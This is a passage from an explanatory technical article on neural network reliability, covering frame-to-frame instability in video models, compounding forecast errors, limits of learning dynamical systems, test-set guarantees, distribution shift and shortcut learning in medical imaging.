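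In a press release about the work, the University of Cambridge said that algorithms can compute stable and accurate networks only in specific cases. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen identified one such case. They designed networks called FIRENETs for certain inverse problems, which involve reconstructing an image or other object from indirect measurements, and proved that these networks are stable.

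## How errors behave over time in video and forecasts

In ordinary video, sensor noise, compression, camera shake and movement alter many pixel values from one frame to the next, and any of these differences can change a network's answer. A network that labels 30 frames a second makes 108,000 predictions an hour, and each could be wrong. The harm depends on how many errors there are, how long they last and whether one error causes others.

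How errors develop over time depends on how a system processes a sequence. Many systems run an image network on each frame separately, so the output for one frame doesn't affect the output for the next. A vision-language model usually takes frames from a whole clip and gives one answer, which can be wrong because the model missed an event or confused the order of events. A forecasting model often takes its own output as its next input, so an error at one step can grow in later ones.

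### Similar frames, different answers

Temporal stability is how little a model's output changes between neighbouring frames when the scene hardly changes. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) made the founding measurement for image classifiers in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*. They picked one frame from each of several thousand videos, along with the ten frames before it and the ten after, about a third of a second in each direction. Four people then compared each neighbouring frame with the chosen one and discarded about a fifth of the pairs because the picture had really changed or the label was wrong. This left 3,139 sets of near-identical frames from two video collections.

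Shankar and colleagues used a worst-frame metric, which gives a classifier credit for a set only if it labels every frame correctly. They report in their abstract that this lowered accuracy by a median of 16 percentage points on the first collection and 10 on the second, although most of the classifiers in their detailed results for the second collection lost 13 points or more. One of the best classifiers, a ResNet-152 with extra training on video frames, fell from 84.8% to 70.2% on the first collection and from 92.9% to 84.7% on the second. So in at least 14.6% of the sets in the first collection, it labelled the chosen frame correctly and a nearly identical frame wrongly.

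Object detectors did no better, with the standard detection score, which runs from 0 to 100, falling by a median of 14 points for three detectors. Some of the errors were in the boxes drawn around objects, because scores still fell by 11 to 12 points when a detector only had to locate each object and not name it.

A worst-frame score can't be higher than the average score, because one wrong frame is enough to fail a whole set. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of frames and each set has 21 frames. If its errors were independent, it would label all 21 correctly in only 0.99²¹ ≈ 81% of sets. If every set were either all right or all wrong, the worst-frame score would be 99%, the same as the average. Shankar and colleagues mention an earlier study of similar videos that found a loss of only about 3%, and they attribute the difference mainly to that study's less strict metric. The average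 is the better guide for a program that sorts holiday videos, but a car may have to react to any frame, so its worst-frame score matters more.

Accuracy can also stay constant while a detector misses different objects from frame to frame. In an example from *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022), a detector found three of four people in each of two frames 0.03 seconds apart, but missed a different person each time. Tung and colleagues therefore measured consistency, the share of objects present in both frames that the detector either finds twice or misses twice. If two people appear in both frames and the detector finds both in the first but only one in the second, consistency is 50%.

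They averaged this over all neighbouring frames in videos from a standard tracking test. Four detectors scored between 83.2% and 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. At 30 frames a second, even a score of 97.1% means that a typical object switches between found and missed almost once a second, and 83.2% means about five switches a second. Simple image processing, such as sharpening or lossy compression, raised consistency by up to 5.1% without lowering accuracy. Like a low flip rate, high consistency is useful only if the outputs are also accurate.

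Newer detectors and classifiers are more accurate than these, but published scores seldom show whether they are also more stable. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of a popular family of detectors, notes that most benchmarks for them still use individual images, and that detecting objects frame by frame can give unstable results when objects are blurred or partly hidden.

*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) compared three methods that use neural networks to label every pixel in drone video. It found that between 15.7% and 29.5% of pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the next. Some of these changes occur because the drone moves and the same pixel then shows a different piece of ground. To remove this effect for one method, the researchers used depth and camera position to match each point on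 the ground across frames. Averaged over five scenes, the share of changed labels fell only from 30.3% to 26.2%, so most of the variation had another cause.

A system in use has no correct labels to compare its detections with, but it can check how well they persist from frame to frame. *PTC-IoU* (2026) pairs overlapping boxes of the same class in neighbouring frames and calculates C / (S₁ + S₂ − C), where S₁ and S₂ are the total confidence of all boxes in each frame and C is the confidence that the paired boxes share. If a detector reports two cars with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, but reports only the first in the next frame, again with a confidence of 0.9, the score is 0.9 / (1.7 + 0.9 − 0.9) = 0.53. The score would be the same if the second car had really left the picture, so a low score can indicate a possible error but can't confirm one.

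### Isolated errors and runs of errors

An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, and a classifier that is right on 99.9% of them gets 108 wrong. Its accuracy is the same whether these errors are isolated, lasting a thirtieth of a second each, or all come in a row. In a row, they last 3.6 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 50 metres.

A majority vote removes isolated errors with little computation. For each frame, the system takes the most common answer among that frame and its two neighbours, so the result is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong. If p is the chance of an error on one frame and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong result is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. With p = 0.001 this is about 0.000003, or roughly 0.3 wrong results an hour instead of 108. The vote delays each result by one frame, because the system has to wait for the next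 frame.

The vote cannot correct two or more consecutive frames with the same wrong label, because each has a neighbour that shares the label. Even moderate clustering of errors removes most of the benefit. Suppose that half of all wrong frames are followed by another wrong frame. Half are then also preceded by one, and if these two events are independent, only a quarter of the wrong frames have correct neighbours on both sides. The vote corrects these 27 frames and leaves the other 81 wrong.

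Errors are likely to cluster in time, because a fixed network gives the same output for the same input, and neighbouring frames of a parked car are almost the same input. Whatever made the car hard to recognise, such as glare or an unusual angle, is usually still there a thirtieth of a second later. *Following the Flow* (2026) found this clustering in existing detectors of small objects that use event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. The detectors found objects in short bursts and mostly missed them during the frequent periods in between. Errors also differ between frames often enough to produce the falls in accuracy that Shankar and colleagues measured, so errors in real video lie somewhere between independent and identical from frame to frame. To know how much a vote across frames will help, an engineer has to measure how long the runs of errors last.

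Voting over more frames can correct longer runs of wrong labels, but it takes more time. *A Two-Stage Detection-Tracking Framework for Stable Apple Quality Inspection* (2026) describes a system that follows each apple along a conveyor belt, classifies it as healthy or defective in every frame, and takes the majority label. Its stability measure is one minus the ratio of label changes to frames, so an apple that changes label three times in 20 frames scores 0.85. The system can wait until an apple has passed before deciding, but a car has to react to a pedestrian who is still in view.

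A majority vote can also introduce errors. If a bruise is visible in only 6 of 20 frames as the apple turns, a classifier that labels every frame correctly will report "defective" 6 times and "healthy" 14 times, so the result of the vote will be "healthy".

### Tracking and smoothing

Tracking programs link detections of the same object across frames, which lets a system keep track of an object when the detector briefly misses it. But some tracking rules can make flicker worse. Many trackers delete an object when the detector misses it and require several new detections before reporting it again, so one missed frame can hide the object for several frames.

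*Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects on small devices, keeps reporting an object that its detector misses if the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. It does so for at most two detector runs in a row, because the tracker has to guess where the unseen object is and the guess gets worse with time. A longer limit would cover longer gaps in detection, but the system would also keep reporting objects that had gone.

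A different approach gives the detector several frames at once. *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025) reports that this substantially improved detection. When the frames were adjacent, seven gave the best results, and accuracy fell with nine. Three frames spaced further apart did as well as the seven or better, which suggests that the extra information comes mostly from the length of time covered.

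For outputs that are numbers, such as distances, the usual remedy is an exponential moving average:

smoothed value now = β × new value + (1 − β) × previous smoothed value

The constant β lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values smooth more. Suppose β is 0.2 and a network has been reporting that the car ahead is 20 metres away. If it wrongly reports 10 metres for one frame, the smoothed distance drops only to 18 metres and then recovers. The formula smooths real changes in the same way, so if another car cuts in at 10 metres, the smoothed distance also drops only to 18 metres at first, and it takes 11 frames, more than a third of a second, to come within a metre of the true distance.

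### Stabilizing adapters

Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, tried to make smoothing depend on what is happening in the scene. They leave the original image network unchanged and attach small networks, called stabilization adapters, to its layers and output. A controller compares the current frame with the previous one and chooses a separate β for each value it smooths, so it can smooth heavily where the picture is still and lightly where something has moved. A more elaborate version also mixes in earlier values from neighbouring positions so it can follow a moving object. The adapters use only current and past frames, so the system never has to wait for a later one.

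Training has to balance accuracy against steadiness. Dutson and colleagues minimise the total error plus λ times the total change between neighbouring outputs. If λ is too high, the adapters learn to ignore real changes. The safe limit is λ = ½. In a simple case, moving one output away from the truth by an amount d adds d to the error. It can reduce the jumps before and after that output by at most d each, which lowers the second term by at most 2λd. When λ is below ½, this reduction is always smaller than the added error, so training does not push a perfectly accurate network to oversmooth.

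At the other extreme, once λ exceeds the number of jumps in a clip, repeating the first output throughout gives the lowest total. Dutson and colleagues trained on eight-frame clips, which have seven jumps, and with λ = 8 the adapters did learn to give a constant output.

They tested the adapters with λ = 0.2 on deliberately damaged video. The results for Depth Anything v2, a network that estimates the distance of every point in a picture, show both a benefit and a drawback. Depth error is the average error as a share of the true distance, and instability is the change between neighbouring outputs.

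| Damage to the video | Depth error without adapters | Depth error with adapters | Instability without adapters | Instability with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patches | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 5.2% | 5.7% | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Missing frames | 6.5% | 5.0% | 14.2 | 4.9 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 5.7% | 6.5% | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Stray black and white dots | 4.7% | 5.6% | 6.8 | 5.0 |

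The outputs became steadier in all five cases, but the estimated distances became slightly less accurate in three of them. The adapters helped most when whole frames were missing, because the previous frames contained information that the current one lacked. These tests used computer-generated indoor scenes, and Dutson and colleagues had some difficulty getting the depth adapters to work as well on real video.

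For image enhancement, the best version reduced variation between frames by up to about 35% and also slightly improved the pictures. A fixed moving average inside a network can instead make the output less accurate and less steady, as it did in a network that removes noise from video. That network estimates the noise in each frame and subtracts it. Because the noise in one frame is unrelated to the noise in the next, averaging the estimates left more noise in the picture.

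### Whether video models use the order of events

A model can avoid flicker by giving a single answer for a whole clip, but such a model usually works from a sample of the frames. If it takes 32 frames from an hour-long lecture, the frames are almost two minutes apart, and it cannot detect anything that happens entirely between them. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 sets of questions about long videos. Giving the model more frames raised accuracy by at least five percentage points on 18 of them.

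A model must also work out the order of events, since opening a door and closing it can produce the same frames in reverse. Song and colleagues shuffled the frames and found that models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy across 51 benchmarks. Many questions can be answered without knowing the order, so this result doesn't show that the models ignore it. For example, one frame may be enough to tell which sport people are playing. On 35 of the 115 benchmarks in the full audit, models given no frames came close to the accuracy of a model given the whole video.

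Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, separated the questions by type and found that models use frame order when the question requires it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two families of video models lost when the frames were shuffled.

| Type of question | Loss for Molmo2 | Loss for Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| How something changed, such as its colour | 37 | 37 |
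| Which event came first | 33 | 30 |
| Direction of movement | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 5 | 1 |
| Which action took place | 1 | 1 |

The two families get the order of events from different sources. Each frame enters the model with a position code, a set of numbers that marks its place in the sequence. Rahman reversed the frames but kept their original position codes. In one clip, a background changed from pink to blue, so the reversed frames showed it changing from blue to pink. Qwen3-VL described the change as blue to pink, while Molmo2 described it as pink to blue, following the position codes. When the codes matched the reversed frames, Molmo2 described the reversed events correctly.

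A fault in the position codes could therefore mislead Molmo2 much more than Qwen3-VL, although the two models score similarly on one of the benchmarks that Rahman used. The conflict is artificial, so it does not show how often either model fails on ordinary video. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights.

Emotion recognition gives a less favourable result for general-purpose models. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), shuffling the frames of short clips hardly affected the scores of vision-language models, and Qwen3-VL even improved slightly on one collection. Specialised video networks did much worse on the shuffled clips, which suggests that the order contained useful information that the general models didn't use. But the specialised networks may have done worse partly because they were trained on frames in the normal order, and a shuffled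 face moves in ways they had never processed.

A more direct test is to ask whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) showed 212 three-second clips of events such as falls, explosions and people cutting things, each in both directions. People were right 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 61.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Most of the models tended to answer "forwards", and GPT-4o did so for 87% of the clips. Neither more frames nor longer reasoning clearly improved the models' scores. People scored high partly because Matta and colleagues kept only clips on which people had largely agreed, but the models scored low on the same clips.

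*Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) tested newer, stronger models on putting shuffled screenshots of computer tasks in the right order. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, got the whole order right in 64.1% of 463 cases and ordered 79% of individual pairs correctly. The test used screenshots rather than video, and one misplaced image made the whole order count as wrong. Even so, a strong model still could not reliably work out the order of events in mid-2026.

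### When outputs become inputs

Some networks forecast one step ahead and then run again on their own forecast. A weather model might predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, use that to predict the next six hours, and continue for 40 steps to make a ten-day forecast. Some video generators similarly produce new frames from the ones they have already made.

Two quantities determine how fast errors can build up when outputs are fed back. Let δ be the largest new error that the network makes at each step, and L the factor by which a step magnifies any error already in its input. If eₙ is the error after n steps, then eₙ₊₁ ≤ L × eₙ + δ. Starting from a perfect input, this gives

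eₙ ≤ δ × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

For a temperature forecast with a new error of at most 0.01 °C per step, the limits are as follows.

| Effect of each step on existing errors | Largest error after 10 steps | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 10% (L = 0.9) | 0.07 °C | 0.10 °C |
| Leaves them unchanged (L = 1) | 0.10 °C | 0.50 °C |
| Magnifies them by 10% (L = 1.1) | 0.16 °C | 11.6 °C |

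After ten steps, the three forecasts look about equally good. A test of short forecasts can therefore miss a difference that becomes large in long ones. The formula gives an upper limit, and actual errors are often smaller because some cancel out.

The error added at each step may also grow as the run continues. Engineers usually train such a network on real data, but after the first step it receives its own slightly wrong outputs as input. If these become unlike anything in the training data, the network may become less accurate.

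Dutson and colleagues measured a failure of this kind in their video adapters, which reuse their own earlier output at every frame. They had trained the adapters on clips of only eight frames. On extremely noisy video, the version that follows moving objects was about six decibels worse than the other methods, meaning its typical error per pixel was about twice as large. The gap appeared only on sequences of hundreds of frames, so an eight-frame test would have missed it. Training on longer clips reduced the gap.

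Jung and colleagues suggest that the changes behind answer flips may build up in the same way when a model writes out its reasoning, because each word becomes part of the input for the next.

### Errors in the network and chaos in the world

A long forecast can fail even if the network is perfect, because small errors in measuring the starting state can grow exponentially. For example, a simple rule takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole-number part, and repeats. If someone measures the starting number with an error of one millionth, the error doubles at each step and after 20 steps is as large as the whole range of possible values. A measurement 1,000 times more precise allows only about ten more steps. This exponential growth of small differences is called chaos, and it happens even though the rule contains no randomness.

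A few observations would be enough to guess this rule, and a network could learn it very accurately. The forecasts would still fail because the system itself doubles every small difference, so a network that reproduces it correctly must do the same. A network that shrank differences would give steady but wrong forecasts.

Better training reduces the network's own errors, but only better measurements reduce the error in the starting state. Researchers can separate the two in a simulation for which they know the exact equations. They run the equations from two slightly different starting states to see how fast the difference grows. They then start the network from exactly one of these states and compare its predictions with the path the equations gave. Any error that appears began in the network, although chaos may have magnified it. If a network loses track of a swinging pendulum, the network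 is almost certainly the cause, because the pendulum's motion isn't chaotic.

### When learning from data must fail

Better training helps only if the data can reveal how the system behaves. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko studied when this is possible in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (2024, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026). They consider a system whose next state depends only on its present state, through an unknown rule F. The data are pairs of a state x and the next state F(x).

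One way to forecast from such data is to look for measurements that change in a simple way. If a cup of coffee is 50 °C warmer than the room and the difference shrinks by 10% a minute, the difference after n minutes will be 50 × 0.9ⁿ °C, with no need to simulate the minutes in between. Complicated systems can have many such measurements, each with its own multiplying factor. Some factors describe decay and others describe cycles, such as the yearly growth and melting of sea ice.

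These factors can be found with the Koopman operator, which turns any measurement of the present state into the same measurement one step later. The operator is linear even when F is not, so the methods for finding the factors of a linear system apply. The full set of factors is called the spectrum. If a measurement follows its factor with an error of at most ε per step, the forecast error after n steps grows roughly in proportion to nε. This is the L = 1 case of the formula for compounding errors.

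Colbrook and colleagues proved that, for two classes of system, no sequence of algorithms always approaches the correct spectrum, however much data it uses. The first class contains continuous, reversible systems on a disk that preserve area, as an idealised system without friction does. The second contains smooth, reversible systems on a line segment, with limits on how abruptly the rule can change. Even an algorithm that makes random choices cannot guarantee more than a 50% chance of success for every system in either class.

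The proofs construct adversarial systems, which alter a system's behaviour in ways that agree with the data. Two obstacles make this possible:

- An algorithm may be unable to tell when it has enough data. Long-run averages settle down eventually, but for some systems they do so more slowly than any limit fixed in advance.
- An algorithm may be unable to distinguish temporary behaviour from the behaviour that remains after it dies away.

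Both obstacles are distinct from chaos. A reversible continuous rule on a line segment either keeps all points in order or reverses their order, so every path settles towards a fixed point or towards alternation between two points. None of these systems is chaotic, yet no general method can learn all their spectra. By contrast, the doubling rule is chaotic but easy to learn.

Additional knowledge can make learning possible. Colbrook and colleagues designed an algorithm that always approaches the right spectrum, with a bound on its error, if the system preserves volume and the user knows how far apart two nearby states can move in one step. If only one of these conditions holds, an algorithm can still succeed in theory by taking two limits in turn, for example by letting the amount of data grow without end, then doing the same with the number of measurements. In practice, nobody can complete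 the first stage, and the data may not show when to stop.

The proofs concern finding the spectrum for every system in a broad class, so an algorithm may still work well on one particular system. A weather network can forecast tomorrow's rain without calculating a spectrum. A University of Cambridge press release describes the results more broadly. It says that there are problems "even the most powerful AI cannot reliably solve" and connects the work with chatbots that make up facts, but the paper says only that its results may help to explain such errors.

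Colbrook and colleagues also applied their methods to Arctic sea ice, using monthly satellite data from 1979 to 2021. The error limits let them discard unreliable factors and keep 17, including a slow decline that an earlier method had hidden among false results. They then forecast which parts of the ocean would be open water between 2012 and 2020, up to six months ahead. Beyond one month, their forecasts were more accurate than those of IceNet, a deep network with 44 million weights, and SEAS5, a leading physics-based model. Their model's error increased very little as the forecasts reached further ahead. The model had at most 260,100 parameters and took less than a second to train on a laptop.

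This comparison shows that some of the error in the earlier long-range forecasts was avoidable and did not come from chaos. However, the new forecasts were markedly less accurate in summer, when the ice depends on its thickness at the start of the melting season. Colbrook and colleagues note that even unlimited data would not remove the errors caused by atmospheric chaos and imperfect observations.

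## What a test score says about new conditions

Engineers learn most of what they know about a network's reliability by running it on images with known labels and counting the errors. If those images are a fair sample of the images the network will be used on, statistics gives a firm guarantee about its average error rate in use, however complicated the network is. The guarantee no longer holds when the network is used under different conditions, such as in another hospital or season.

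### What a fair test guarantees

Suppose a network is right on a share a of n test images, and its true accuracy over all images from the same source is A. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the risk of a misleading test:

chance that a and A differ by ε or more ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.0136, the right-hand side is 0.05, so with 95% confidence the measured accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. Halving this margin takes four times as many images. The formula does not depend on the network's size, so the guarantee applies even to networks far too large to verify.

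The formula assumes that the test images come from the same source as the future ones, and that engineers did not use the test images to train or choose the network. It also assumes that the test images are independent of each other. Ten thousand neighbouring frames from one video do not count as 10,000 independent images, because they are nearly identical.

The guarantee covers the average, not any one image or group. If 1% of the test images show people in wheelchairs, a detector could miss all of them and still score 99%. The test contains only 100 such images, so the margin for that group is 13.6 points.

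A network that makes no errors on a test can still make them later. If it fails at a rate p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if a network passes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. For 10,000 images, that limit is 0.03%. At that rate, a network processing 30 frames a second would make about 32 errors an hour.

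Showing that an event is rare takes a lot of testing. To show that its cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate of road deaths in the United States, a company would need about 300 million miles without one. A thousand cars that each drove 300 miles a day would take 1,000 days to cover that distance. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles. Even cars with a true rate of one fatal crash per 200 million miles, half the allowed rate, would have a 78% chance of failing the 300-million-mile test.

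The company would probably update its software several times in those 1,000 days. A retrained network can fail on different images, so the miles apply only to the version that drove them. The company can argue that the new version is similar enough for the old miles to count, but its confidence then depends on that argument as well as on the statistics. Less serious crashes happen more often, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles, which is one reason robotaxi safety records include them.

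### Kinds of distribution shift

A difference between the inputs met in use and those used for training and testing is a distribution shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, point out that engineers can seldom train a network on exactly the distribution it will meet, so some shift is inevitable. Researchers distinguish several kinds:

- In covariate shift, the images change but the right label for any given image does not. A detector trained by day may have to work at night.
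- In label shift, the categories become more or less common. Pneumonia is more frequent in winter.
- In concept shift, the right label for the same image changes, for example because doctors adopt a new definition of a disease.

Label shift can make a network's answers less trustworthy even if it handles each kind of image as well as before. Suppose a network flags 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If half the patients have pneumonia, 90% of the flagged patients are ill, but if only 5% have it, that figure falls to 32%.

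A network that makes yes-or-no decisions compares its score with a threshold, and a threshold chosen in one place may not suit another. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two networks trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It measured their AUROC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition above a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). At a new hospital, one network still ranked patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) well (AUROC above 0.82), but with the old threshold, the share of edema cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. For some other conditions, the share detected rose. New thresholds could correct much of this, but someone would first have to label X-rays from the new hospital.

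When new conditions change only the mix of images, engineers can estimate the new accuracy by reweighting the old test results. Suppose a detector is right on 98% of daytime images and 80% of night images, and 10% of the test images were taken at night. Its test score is 96.2%. For a taxi that works half its hours at night, the expected accuracy is 89%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this method, called importance weighting, and its usual assumption that the right label for a given image has not changed. The method also needs test images from every condition, so a test set without snow gives no estimate for snow.

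### ImageNet rebuilt

Distribution shift can occur even when researchers try hard to avoid it. ImageNet's creators collected photographs from websites such as Flickr and paid online workers to select the ones that showed the named object. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated these steps to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). The classifiers of the time scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

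Chance could not explain so large a drop. Excessive tuning to the old test set probably wasn't the cause either, because it should have hurt the newest classifiers most, but they lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. Recht and colleagues suspected that their photographs were a little harder to classify. They made three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled Flickr photographs, differing only in how readily workers had selected each photograph. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the easiest set, 3.2 points lower on the middle one and 11.8 points lower on the hardest, which was meant to match ImageNet.

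Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a flaw in the matching. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new photographs by the share of workers who selected each one, but the share was noisy because they had asked only about ten workers per photograph. The Flickr pool contained many unclear photographs, and some got a high share by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph, the average share was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for the noise, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop they measured remained unexplained.

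The classifiers were therefore less fragile than the first result suggested. But a difference in difficulty that careful researchers had missed still lowered accuracy by about eight points, nearly six times the margin Hoeffding's inequality gives for 10,000 images.

### Accuracy on the line

Every classifier lost accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on the new photographs was roughly 1.11 times accuracy on the original ones, minus 20.2 points, so a classifier that had scored 80% would score about 69%.

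Miller and colleagues looked for similar patterns in other shifts by testing more than 3,000 trained models. They measured each model's accuracy on images like its training data and on shifted images, then converted both figures with Φ⁻¹, the function also used in the formula for randomized smoothing. For many shifts, the results lay almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern they named accuracy on the line. The pattern held across different model designs, training times and amounts of training data.

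Recht and colleagues suggest how such a line could arise. Suppose each network has a skill s, each image has a difficulty t, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − t). In the simplest case, all images are equally hard. If s − t is 1 for one network and 2 for another, their accuracies are 84% and 98%. A shift that raises the difficulty by 0.5 lowers them to 69% and 93%. The networks stay in the same order, and after conversion with Φ⁻¹ both accuracies have dropped by 0.5. They offer this model as an illustration, not as the true cause. It assumes that an image hard for one network is hard for all, which may not be true if networks rely on different cues.

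For some changes in conditions, a network's accuracy on familiar data does not reliably predict its accuracy on new data. In the Camelyon17 collection, networks are trained to detect breast cancer in images of tissue, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Averaging ten training runs of each design did not remove this variation.

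### Agreement on the line

An engineer needs labelled images from the new setting to find where the accuracy line lies. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered a way to estimate it without labels:

1. Run a large group of networks on the old test images and on unlabelled images from the new setting.
2. For each pair of networks, calculate the share of images that get the same label from both, first on the old images and then on the new ones.
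3. Convert these shares with Φ⁻¹ and fit a straight line to them.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use its slope and height to convert each network's old accuracy into an estimate of its new accuracy.

For artificial fog on CIFAR-10 photographs, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clear images has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so its estimated value in fog is 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which corresponds to 88.3% accuracy. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted using the true labels gives 87.4%.

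The table shows how well a straight line fits the results for five shifts. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shift | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet photographs | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.738 | 0.424 |
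| Tumour tissue from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Where the lines fit well, the estimates were wrong by two percentage points or less on average. The lines for agreement and accuracy also fit poorly in the same cases, so an engineer who sees a poor fit for agreement knows not to rely on the estimate. Nobody knows why agreement and accuracy follow the same line, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that no method can work for every shift without further assumptions. If a shift caused all the networks to make the same mistake, they would still agree with each other and the estimate would be too high.

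Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, raise a similar objection to methods that use only the tested network's own outputs, because a shift in conditions can amplify the network's biases. They combine the network's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measure how closely the network agrees with the combination. This gave better performance estimates across a range of datasets, but it can still fail if the general-purpose model makes the same errors as the network.

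### Failures hidden by the average

Even when networks with higher accuracy on familiar images also have higher average accuracy on new ones, the opposite can be true for a large group of the new images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 networks to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any of a set of conditions. The training images came from four collections and the new images from a fifth. Accuracy on the familiar collections had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all 71,433 new X-rays. But a search program found 55,000 of the new X-rays (77%) on which the correlation was −0.60.

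These results are compatible because a large difference on a minority of the images can outweigh a small difference on the rest. Suppose one network's accuracy is 20 percentage points higher than another's on a quarter of the images and two points lower on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 3.5 points higher, although it is worse on three-quarters of the images.

A program that searches for a negative correlation might find one in any data by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore calculated the correlations with networks that the search had not used, and the pattern persisted even when those networks had a different kind of design. Randomly chosen groups of X-rays kept the positive correlation, while the X-rays misclassified most often had almost none. The reversed group varied widely in size. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, it was only 6% of the new images.

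In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, one of the researchers states the finding more strongly, saying that the best model on average could be the worst for up to 75% of the new data. A correlation of −0.60 means that the more accurate networks tended to do worse on those X-rays, though the most accurate network was not necessarily the worst.

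*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) suggests why researchers find the upward line so often. According to the paper, most of the leading test sets for distribution shift leave misleading cues intact, so a network that depends on such a cue scores well on both the old and the new images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend, because a network may use irrelevant details to memorise them. Stopping the training earlier restored the usual line in an experiment with satellite images.

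Some measurements may predict certain kinds of transfer better than accuracy does. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) compared two published sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 network designs. The newer set was always more accurate on ImageNet. But for designs where the older set represented the images of each category in a more varied way, the older set adapted better to categories it had not been trained on. This result concerns new categories, so it may not apply to a network that does the same task in a new hospital.

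### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but is not part of it. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, training lowers the loss by making the network treat grass as a sign of a cow. A test on similar photographs will not reveal the problem, but the network may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

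A well-known medical case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let out the air around the lung, so a hospital's archive contains many X-rays taken after treatment that show the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored a network trained on NIH X-rays separately on images with and without drains. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), the AUROC was 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

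The overall score can hide this gap. If 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung had drains, and both groups were compared with the same patients without a collapsed lung, the overall AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.940 + 0.2 × 0.770 = 0.906. But the patients who most need the diagnosis have not been treated yet, and the relevant figure for them is 0.770. The gap does not prove that the network relied on drains, because patients with drains may also have had larger, more obvious collapses. A direct test would add or remove the drain and leave the rest of the X-ray unchanged.

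The drain is a sign that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test at another hospital is not enough to expose this kind of dependence, because doctors there also act on their suspicions and the same cue is present. Its main example is a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from health records instead of images. An early version had an AUROC of 0.62 over all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When only predictions made before doctors had begun to plan treatment were counted, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

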